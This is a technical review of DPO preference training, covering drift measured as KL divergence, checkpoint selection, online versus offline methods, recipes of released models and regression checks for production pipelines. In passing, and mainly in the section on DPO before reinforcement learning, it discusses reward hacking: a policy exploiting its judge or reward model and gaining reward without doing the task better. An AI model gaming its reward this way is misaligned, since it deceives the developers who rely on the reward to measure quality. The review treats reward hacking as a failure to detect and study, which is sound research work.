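With β = 0.1, the final KL divergence is 9 nats at the lower learning rate and 23 nats at the higher one. With β = 0.03 and the lower learning rate, it is 22 nats, almost the same as with β = 0.1 and the higher rate.

The highest win rate is 55.8%, at 28 nats. If any two checkpoints get different results on 20% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is about 1.4 points. Eight checkpoints, including the best, have win rates of 53.0% or above, which puts them within two standard errors of the best. The three that drifted least are at 10, 12 and 13 nats.

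This does not prove that they are equally good. With fewer prompts, more checkpoints would qualify, including some that need more training. The developer therefore retests these three, at 10, 12 and 13 nats, and the apparent best, at 28 nats, on 2,000 fresh prompts, where the standard error of a difference is 1.0 point. The three now score 51.9%, 53.9% and 53.7%, and the apparent best scores 54.3%. The checkpoint at 10 nats is significantly worse than the apparent best, by 2.4 points, so the developer chooses the one at 12 nats, which has less than half the drift of the apparent best. The 95% interval for the difference in win rate between those two runs from 2.4 points worse to 1.6 points better for the chosen checkpoint, so a developer who cannot accept a 2.4-point loss needs more prompts.

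### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

In the example, the score of the checkpoint that looked best fell from 55.8% to 54.3% on fresh prompts, as often happens when noise makes a checkpoint look better than it is. If all 16 checkpoints were equally good and any two got different results on 20% of the prompts, the highest score would be about 1.8 points too high on average. Searching over more settings or checkpoints increases this bias.

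A second set of prompts corrects this bias but not the judge's systematic errors. Choosing among several finalists on the second set brings back a little of the bias, so a published win rate should come from a third set. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) similarly chooses β and the learning rate by results on a separate set of evaluations.

The scores of nearby settings can also help show whether a top score was luck. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' grid for Llama 3.1 8B, the ORPO loss had the highest length-controlled win rate, 28.3%, and IPO was next with 28.2%. But ORPO's three best settings averaged only 25.7%, the lowest of the four pairwise losses, while IPO's averaged 27.1%. A developer who can do only a few runs would be safer with IPO.

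### Rules for stopping

Held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop training or which settings to use, although it is the easiest signal to monitor. In Barla and colleagues' DPO runs, higher held-out losses went with higher win rates, and stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a worse checkpoint. Mahadik and colleagues found that loss was also a poor basis for choosing between settings. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, the setting with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 for chat quality.

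Losses at different values of β are not comparable. For the same policy, a log-ratio difference of 10 nats gives a DPO loss of 0.313 at β = 0.1 and 0.644 at β = 0.01. Loss is an unreliable guide to quality even among runs with the same β, where the correlation between low loss and overall quality ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

Judged quality measures what the developer cares about. Developers can track it by evaluating saved checkpoints, although Barla and colleagues argue that win rates are impossible to monitor during training. In their experiments, evaluating an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on one GPU, while training it for an epoch took 3.6 hours. Mahadik and colleagues spent 29% of their computing time on evaluation, which used eleven benchmarks and two judges.

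Stopping at the first drop in judged quality is risky because the scores are noisy. If true quality is rising by one point per checkpoint and the standard error of the difference between consecutive scores is 1.4 points, the next score will be lower 24% of the time. If there is enough compute, finishing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterwards is safer.

A KL ceiling stops training once drift reaches a preset value. Measuring drift requires samples from the policy but no judge, so a developer can do it often. However, the right ceiling depends on the task, the response length and the model, and a policy can lose quality before it reaches the ceiling that was set. A ceiling is most useful for repeated runs on similar data, once an earlier plot of quality against drift has shown where quality starts to fall.

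Stopping after a fixed share of an epoch needs no measurements, but it transfers worst between datasets. At 128 pairs per batch, a quarter of an epoch was about 500 updates on Mahadik and colleagues' main dataset and 117 on UltraFeedback. A run planned to be short usually drifts less than a long run stopped early, because its learning rate reaches zero sooner. A developer who has found a good checkpoint should keep it instead of retraining with a shorter schedule.

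### Adjusting β during training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, argue that the best β depends on the preference pairs. They trained Pythia 1.4B on Anthropic's dialogues, where the two responses in a pair are often similar in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with samples from a small SFT model, which widened the gap in quality, a larger β helped.

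Their method therefore sets β separately for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α · (M − M₀)].

M is the batch's average margin, M₀ is a moving average of M over earlier batches, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 0.5, β is 0.16 for a batch with M = 1.5 and 0.07 for one with M = 0. The method also samples 80% of the pairs in each batch, favoring those with margins near M₀, to reduce the influence of outliers and wrong labels.

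The table shows win rates on Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| DPO with adaptive β | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| DPO with filtering | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain in the small model, and adaptive β accounts for more of it in the larger one. When 40% of the pairs had a wide gap, setting β for each pair lowered the win rate from 29.2% to 16.8%, while setting it for each batch raised the win rate to 34.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B from 21.0% to 23.6%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%.

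β-DPO also beat DPO in a later paper, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), winning 57.6% of comparisons for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With 224 prompts and one seed, the standard error is about 3 points, so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

β-DPO is not a way to limit total drift. M₀ follows the margins as they grow, so the average β stays close to β₀ throughout training. The variation between batches may also be slight. If margins have a standard deviation of 1 and each batch contains 64 randomly chosen pairs, α = 0.6 typically changes β by only 7% or 8%. Wu and colleagues compared win rates without plotting them against KL divergence, so it is unclear whether β-DPO delays overoptimization. Developers still have to choose β₀ and the learning rate.

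### Moving the weights back toward the reference model

If a policy has drifted too far, a developer can reduce the drift without further training by interpolating between its weights, θ, and those of the reference model:

θ_λ = θ_ref + λ · (θ − θ_ref).

Setting λ = 1 gives the trained policy, and λ = 0 gives the reference model. If the policy was trained with an adapter, applying λ only requires multiplying the adapter's contribution by it.

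In a simple model whose logits are linear in its weights, the interpolated policy is

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π(y|x)^λ.

This is the RLHF optimum for the same implicit reward with β/λ in place of β, so λ = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β. The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which the policy moved most of its probability to C, a response that appears in no pair.

| Policy | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) | KL (nats) |
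|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Trained policy | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 3.23 |

Interpolating toward the reference model weakens the effect of a wrong implicit reward but doesn't correct it. Halfway back to the reference model, B is still much less likely than it was before training. C has lost most of the probability it wrongly gained, but it is still 18 times as likely as it was before training.

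Real networks are not linear in their weights, so the drift and quality of an interpolated model cannot be known with certainty in advance. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives some theoretical support for interpolation by bounding how far a mixture of two preference-trained models can fall short of the best model for a mixed preference. The argument assumes that the path between the two models passes through a region of high reward. The theorem covers only paths between preference-trained models, so it does not show that a path back to the reference model preserves quality. Developers should therefore measure the KL divergence and win rate at several values of λ, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and treat these models as additional checkpoints in the selection procedure.

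## Deciding between offline training, online sampling and reinforcement learning

A developer with a set of preference pairs has three main options: train offline on those pairs, train online with the same loss on fresh samples from the policy, or use reinforcement learning to increase the reward directly instead of fitting a margin between two responses. Methods that sample from the policy usually score higher in published comparisons, but they require more compute and can also overoptimize.

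### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, every method should start from the same model and learn from the same preference labels. An online method can use the same labels by training its reward model on the offline pairs. The reward model then scores new samples from the policy, so no new human judgments are added. The same judge should score all the trained policies, and it should not be the reward model used in training.

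Researchers should also compare quality at equal KL divergence. Suppose an online run ends at 15 nats with a win rate of 56%, and an offline run ends at 40 nats with a win rate of 50%. If the offline run also had a win rate of 56% at 15 nats, the methods were equally good at that divergence and the offline run went on too long.

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is imperfect because one policy may drift toward longer answers and another toward better ones, so the height of each curve's peak also matters. Each method also needs its own search over settings. Researchers should report how much compute each method uses, because a developer could use the budget for online sampling to get more labels or run a wider search instead.

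### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

Tang and colleagues met most of these conditions but did not match compute. They used a gold preference model to relabel four datasets: summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues and Chatbot Arena conversations. They then trained the offline policies on the relabeled pairs with the IPO loss. For the online policies, they trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs, used it to label fresh samples from the policy and applied the same loss. They tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline, but only one configuration online, which earlier work had tuned on summarization.

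Quality rose and then fell under both kinds of training. At equal KL divergence, the online policies were generally better, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

To test whether online training does better because it uses more varied responses, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting weights and updates are the same. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling lowered quality considerably. Training therefore seems to work best on responses close to those the policy currently generates,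 although the match need not be exact. This is consistent with the coverage theorems, which concern the minimum of a loss and not the policy reached after a limited number of updates.

Better responses did not close the gap either. When the final online policy wrote both responses in each pair and the gold model labeled them, offline training improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairing responses from an early and a late online checkpoint did not help, even though the responses clearly differed in quality. Pairing a response from the SFT model with one from an early online checkpoint worked much better, about as well as the original data. So at least one response in each pair should be one the starting model might write.

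The gap between online and offline training also appears with a loss that does not compare two responses. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better of two responses, online training kept its advantage on two of three datasets. With this loss, however, the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the difference. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. All of these policies were T5 models, which are old and small by current standards, so the gap may be a different size in newer models.

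### PPO against DPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO. When Llama 2 7B was trained with each method on Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons with offline DPO, and DPO's answer in 30%. Against iterative DPO, it preferred PPO's answer in 36% and DPO's in 28%.

Their safety experiment shows how much the data can affect such a comparison. When DPO started from a model that had never seen the safety dataset, the trained model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%, but made the answers less helpful. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% after four rounds. PPO reached 99.5%, with much more helpful answers than iterative DPO.

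The programming results depend heavily on tuning. On introductory problems from the APPS benchmark, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% within five attempts after SFT, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. But Xu and colleagues reached 44.4% only after they normalized PPO's advantages (its estimates of how much better a response did than expected), enlarged the batch and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. Their first PPO configuration solved 18.0%, so a comparison at that stage would have favored DPO.

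DPO may have needed similar care. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the model solved 15.2% before training. After an epoch of offline DPO, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. The run seems to have collapsed, so it is probably not a fair test of DPO. PPO reached 22.4%, but its reward came from running the programs on real tests, so the result does not show how well PPO works with an imperfect reward model.

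In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five preference datasets, using the same labels for DPO and for PPO's reward model. Averaged over the datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model.

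Ivison and colleagues found that replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the best-of-16 sampling score by 4.2 points but PPO's average score by only 0.6. They also found that longer PPO training kept raising AlpacaEval scores while accuracy on grade-school math and on following precise instructions fell. Someone who tracks only one chat benchmark can therefore miss the point at which reinforcement learning starts to do harm.

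Both papers report an advantage for PPO, but neither makes its main comparison at equal KL divergence, so part of the advantage could come from differences in how far each method moved the policy.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment implies that slightly outdated samples might be good enough. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They generated responses with a copy of the policy and refreshed the copy at different intervals. Fully online DPO refreshes it after every update, semi-online DPO refreshes it after every few updates, and offline DPO never does. They also trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by how its reward compares with the group's average.

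For mathematics, an automatic check of the final answer labeled the responses. For chat, an existing reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. The table shows accuracy on Math500, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard, all in percent.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
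| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO lagged either because its pairs became outdated or because the runs drifted by different amounts, which Lanchantin and colleagues did not control for. Unfamiliar responses from other models do not explain the lag, since the starting model itself wrote the offline pairs. Refreshing every 100 updates was enough for mathematics but too unstable for chat, where 100 updates meant about three passes through the 1,000 training prompts. GRPO had no consistent advantage over online DPO, so sampling from a recent policy seems to matter more than the choice between these two losses.

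Online training also caused problems. In mathematics, the next-token distributions became much more concentrated, and responses sometimes collapsed to a very short length when the reference model stayed fixed. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model favored length. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, although both chat scores rose sharply. With training on both chat and math prompts, Math500 accuracy was 57.3%.

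Semi-online training is more efficient than fully online training because many machines can generate responses in parallel between refreshes. Sampling is especially expensive when a response requires paid tools. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees for an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web to answer research questions. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

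They therefore trained their final agent offline, with SFT on 33,000 recorded searches and then DPO on 21,000 pairs. It scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, slightly above the 25.5 of a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with online reinforcement learning. But an online-trained agent the same size as theirs scored 31.8. These agents differ in their data and starting models, so the scores do not isolate the effect of online training. DPO added only 1 to 4 points to the SFT model's scores on the six benchmarks, so most of the agent's ability came from imitation.

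### Why sampling can help without new labels

In theory, online training with a learned reward model need not help at all. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and offline training reach the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the optimal policies. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the preference pairs, so sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer.

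They nevertheless found a clear gap between online and offline training in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of updates for both methods. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the offline pairs selected the best and the worst. The win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with online training across a range of dataset sizes. Online training also scored better on an objective that combined the likelihood of the data with a penalty on the KL divergence, although they did not compare win rates at equal KL divergence.

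Swamy and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over offline training to good answers being easier to recognize than to produce. If the reward follows a simple rule, a reward model can learn that rule from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches all policies. Enough preference data would remove this advantage.

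Two experiments tested the idea by making summaries about as hard to write as to judge. With two-word summaries, a round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. When the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary of the same post, online DPO gave no improvement.

Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers them better, which should also help offline training do well. A reward model cannot measure overlap with a reference summary it has never seen, so its labels would be poor regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. The experiment on Hamiltonian cycles by Razin, Lin and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, because the implicit reward learned to recognize correct routes while the model still could not write them.

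### When theory favors DPO

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. They assume unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on pairs from the reference model, and measure quality as the true reward minus the KL penalty. Under these conditions, the better method depends on whether the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward or the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy.

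| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

DPO has the advantage over RLHF when the reward model is small or badly trained, because such a model loses information that a capable policy could have learned directly from the pairs. RLHF does better when the policy is too limited, as in the earlier example of a policy with one weight. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can still do worse in that case with online sampling, even if the sampling scheme is designed to make its loss resemble the RLHF objective. If both models are too limited but can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

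Small experiments with GPT-2 Large fit these predictions. RLHF did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model.

Limited data can separate the methods even when both models are capable enough. Suppose a response has d features, only k of which affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this simplicity. DPO has a harder target, because the probability of an early token must reflect the value of everything that might follow it, and that value can depend on all d features. In a two-token example, Shi and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward shrinks in proportion to

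- k · log d/n for a reward model
- d/n for DPO

where n is the number of pairs. With 4,096 features, 5% of which matter, the first expression is about 2.4 times smaller than the second, ignoring constants.

The reward model achieves this rate only with a hard-to-compute estimator that limits the number of features it uses. The proven error of a practical alternative shrinks only as √(k · log d/n). The d/n lower limit on DPO's error applies when n is at least about d², and with that many pairs the practical estimator's bound is larger than d/n, so it doesn't prove an advantage over DPO. Ordinary reward model training uses neither estimator. In the GPT-2 experiments, explicit rewards were still more accurate than implicit ones, especially with few pairs, which is more direct evidence that explicit reward models need less data.

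### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

A developer can also use DPO before reinforcement learning, which can help when the starting model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples has only an 8% chance of containing a correct answer. When all eight are wrong, there is no correct answer for GRPO to reinforce or for DPO to pair with a wrong one. If offline training raises the success rate to 10%, the chance rises to 57%.

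Swamy and colleagues improved an offline DPO policy further with a round of online DPO, even though the reward model for that round had learned from the same preference pairs as the policy. This result is some direct evidence for online sampling after offline training, but it does not test reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO, because the second stage used a DPO loss.

A second training stage after DPO adds to the model's drift from the original SFT model, but the stage's KL penalty usually measures distance only from the DPO checkpoint. As in iterative DPO, the developer should keep tracking the KL divergence from the original SFT model and have people recheck the reward model on the newest responses.

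The best β for a DPO stage that precedes reinforcement learning is uncertain. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that a large β makes the later stage more vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without doing the task better. They trained Qwen3 14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then used reinforcement learning to train each policy on grade-school mathematics questions, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward. Their measure of damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

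This is weak evidence. Three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so an exact rank test cannot give the reported p < 0.05. The online KL penalty also grew with β, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the DPO stage.

The measure of damage is also doubtful. It takes the gap between the reward models' score and the true accuracy, each divided by its initial value, and sums only the positive parts. The gap was negative for most of training, which means that accuracy had grown proportionally more than the reward, the opposite of reward hacking. At the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million. An initial accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 10⁻⁷.

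Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β concentrates the policy's probabilities and leaves it less room to explore, but this mechanism has little support either. The entropies after DPO were nearly equal, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the policy with the largest β became slightly more varied during reinforcement learning. Their proof sketch also implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. The paper is therefore not a good reason to lower β. A better test would start the same reinforcement learning run, with the same KL penalty, from several DPO checkpoints.

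### Conditions that favor each option

| Option | Favorable conditions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Sampling or judging is expensive, the pairs resemble the model's own responses, and any affordable reward model would be much weaker than the policy | An early peak in quality |
| Semi-online or online DPO | A judge is accurate on new responses, and the developer can afford repeated sampling | The policy exploits the judge |
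| Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks or a strong reward model can score single responses, many useful prompts have no labels, or only a small part of the policy is trainable | Instability, and more settings to tune |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | The starting model seldom produces a response worth rewarding | Drift accumulates over both stages |

Online methods can train on unlabeled prompts, which can be a considerable advantage. Offline DPO cannot use such prompts until someone has generated and labeled responses to them. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and accuracy on the test problems rose from 46% to 62%. More prompts do not always help, though. When they added math and programming prompts to the general mixture for a Llama 3 model, its average score fell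 from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

If none of these conditions clearly favors one method, a developer can tune offline DPO first, then train for one round on fresh pairs sampled from the best checkpoint. Human comparisons at equal KL divergence would show whether the fresh pairs helped. If the pairs didn't help, the reward model or judge may be the problem, and it would be better to check its accuracy on the new responses than to start reinforcement learning with the same reward.

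## Guarding a production pipeline against degradation

When developers release a new version of a model every few weeks, its quality can decline gradually even if each training run looks sound. Published recipes for released models describe useful precautions, but few include measurements of how quality changes as the model drifts.

### Recipes of released models

Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO in each of six rounds, at β = 0.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team used mainly the newest comparisons, which came from the best models of earlier rounds, and discarded pairs with responses of similar quality. It also excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the loss because it had seen models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO pushes their probabilities up and down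 at once. An added SFT term with weight 0.2 kept the chosen responses from losing probability.

The Tülu models switched from ordinary DPO to length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports training Tülu 2 with ordinary DPO for three epochs at β = 0.1. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the developers tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and that only the last beat the starting checkpoint overall. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reuses the Tülu 3 settings and gives β as 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists the same β for Apertus 8B, OLMo 2 7B and SmolLM 3.

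*Olmo 3* (2025) contains the clearest evidence from a released model that more preference training can hurt. Scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then leveled off or fell, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not yet leveled off at that point. No single amount of data was best for every task, so the developers tuned the amount along with the learning rate. Geng and colleagues had similarly found that a subset of their 264,806 pairs usually worked slightly better than the full set.

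Mistral used online DPO for *Ministral 3* (2026). The reward model estimates the probability that each of two sampled responses is better, rather than picking a winner. The loss weights both possible orderings by these probabilities, which gives the margin a finite optimum. A response that falls into an endless loop automatically loses. Mistral found that the online method aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline training did.

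*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Japanese and English models whose last training stage was DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Each SFT model generated four responses per prompt, and another model scored them to form preference pairs. The evaluation compares the finished models with other models but not with their own SFT versions, so it does not show how much DPO helped.

| Model | Loss | β | Preference data |
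|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO with an SFT term | 0.1 | Mainly the newest batches, over six rounds |
| Tülu 3 | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | Partly the model's own responses |
| Olmo 3 | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, one epoch |
| Ministral 3 | Online DPO with probabilities as labels | Rescaled | New pairs throughout training |
| LLM-jp-4 | DPO on summed log-probabilities | 0.5 | 144,131 or 154,561 pairs, two epochs |

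These values of β are not directly comparable, because length normalization changes the scale. If both responses have 250 tokens, β = 5 in the length-normalized loss acts like 5/250 = 0.02 in the ordinary one, which is 25 times smaller than LLM-jp-4's value. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) raised β to 2.0 for this reason when it added length normalization. If β = 5 were copied into code that sums log-probabilities, a pair's gradient would halve after the difference of log-ratios changed by only 0.22 nats, instead of the 55 nats it would take at β = 0.02.

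### DPO's place in late 2026

DPO is no longer central to the most ambitious published recipes. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a common open recipe from 2024 that ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. After DeepSeek R1 in 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning became the main stage. Several 2026 recipes train many specialist models, then train one general model to match the relevant specialist's next-token probabilities on responses the general model samples itself. None of the 2026 recipes in the survey lists a DPO stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes the training of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 as imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

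DPO remains common in smaller open models, often alongside reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) combines DPO with a classification loss before four reinforcement learning stages, while the Ministral 3 reasoning models undergo online DPO after reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of post-training.

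DPO can also bring gains that the other stages do not. More SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but DPO improved it when the developers paired those responses with much weaker ones. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 with DPO in between, though each figure comes from a single evaluation run. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert judges that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, which fits these recipes.

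### Checking each new batch of pairs

Simple checks on a new batch find duplicates, test questions, near-ties and habits that training would amplify. Meta removed excess emojis and exclamation points from Llama 3's data and limited the share of answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry". NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen responses. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, so its developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. LLM-jp-4's developers excluded pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

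A batch can pass all these checks and still not improve the model. When Olmo 3's developers switched to a better judge and newer models to write the responses, the average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the older data. They suspected that the responses had all become too good to provide a clear contrast. Adding responses from weak models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the score to 57.4. Adding programming prompts lowered programming scores. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a mixed dataset improved a small model's average by 3.2 points, while datasets each built from a single pair of models improved it by 0.2 to 1.3.

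The best way to test a batch of training data is to compare two short training runs, one with the batch and one without it. Even this can miss harm that appears only in a longer run or in rare situations.

### Freezing and versioning the reference model

Each run needs a permanent record of the reference model's weights, tokenizer, chat template and numerical precision. The DPO loss should be 0.693 before the first update. Any other value suggests the trainer has loaded the wrong reference. Lambert recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them, which saves memory but makes this mistake easier to make. If the stored values for a pair are off by 10 nats and β is 0.1, the pair's loss starts at 0.313 or 1.313, depending on the direction of the error.

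The starting loss will still be 0.693 if an error affects both the policy and the reference model, such as a chat template that differs from the one used in SFT. Comparing the exact tokens catches some of these errors. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a 2026 paper on capability loss under DPO, used models whose tokenizer files differed, but it reports that the files produced identical tokens for all 6,024 strings in its evaluation and preference data.

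### How drift accumulates over rounds

If each round starts with a new reference model, freezing that model during the round limits drift only within the round. In a simple model, each round shifts a normal distribution without changing its spread, and the KL divergence from the original grows with the square of the total shift. Suppose every round ends 4 nats from its own reference model, so the dashboard shows 4 nats each time. After six rounds, the policy is 24 nats from the original model if the shifts are in unrelated directions, and 144 nats if they are all in the same direction.

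A single habit can spread in the same way. Suppose 1% of responses end with a stock phrase that the judge scores slightly higher, and each round triples the odds of the phrase.

| Round | Responses with the phrase | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 21.4% | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 45.0% | 0.14 | 1.39 |

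The KL divergence from the original model is about five times the sum of the divergences for the four steps, yet no single step is large enough to attract attention. Similarly, a release test that lets a safety score fall by one point per release lets it fall by six points over six releases. Developers should therefore compare every candidate with both the current release and a fixed early model.

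More training rounds do not always improve quality. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), iterative DPO barely changed the average benchmark score, from 52.8 to 52.9, but raised average answer length from 372 to 400 tokens. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds and chose a checkpoint by validation performance instead of using the last one.

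### Automatic alarms

Alarms compare samples from the policy with samples from earlier runs that turned out well, on the same prompts.

| Signal | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the original and current reference models | Training that is too aggressive | A large change on a few prompts |
| Mean length and share of answers that hit the length limit | Padding and endless answers | Worse content at the same length |
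| Repeated phrases and malformed endings | Collapse into loops or broken formatting | Fluent but false answers |
| Log-probability of chosen responses | Likelihood displacement | Whether the lost probability went to good or bad responses |

If KL divergence rises by 50 nats on 1% of prompts, the average rises by only 0.5 nats, so it helps to track the highest values and each category of prompt separately. The log-probability of chosen responses also falls in good runs, so a fall should lead someone to read samples rather than automatically block a release.

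These alarms are most useful against obvious breakdowns. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) got malformed essay feedback after two epochs of DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and switched to one epoch at half that rate. Detecting rare failures takes many samples. If none of 500 responses loops, the true rate could still be 0.6%, which would be 6,000 responses a day for a service that writes a million a day.

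*MINT* (2026) treats a falling validation loss, 84% accuracy on held-out pairs and a steadily growing margin as signs of stable training without overoptimization, but none of these metrics shows how good the policy's own responses are.

### Regression tests and human judgments

A regression suite runs the same tests on every candidate model to find abilities that training has damaged. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2% to 69.7% and the MATH score from 74.4 to 86.6, but lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. At 7 billion parameters, safety hardly changed, but the score on one programming test fell from 20.0 to 18.8. Because the losses differ between sizes, a recipe that passes at one size needs retesting at another. Recipes with an SFT term also need these tests, since *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*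 found losses on some tasks despite including one.

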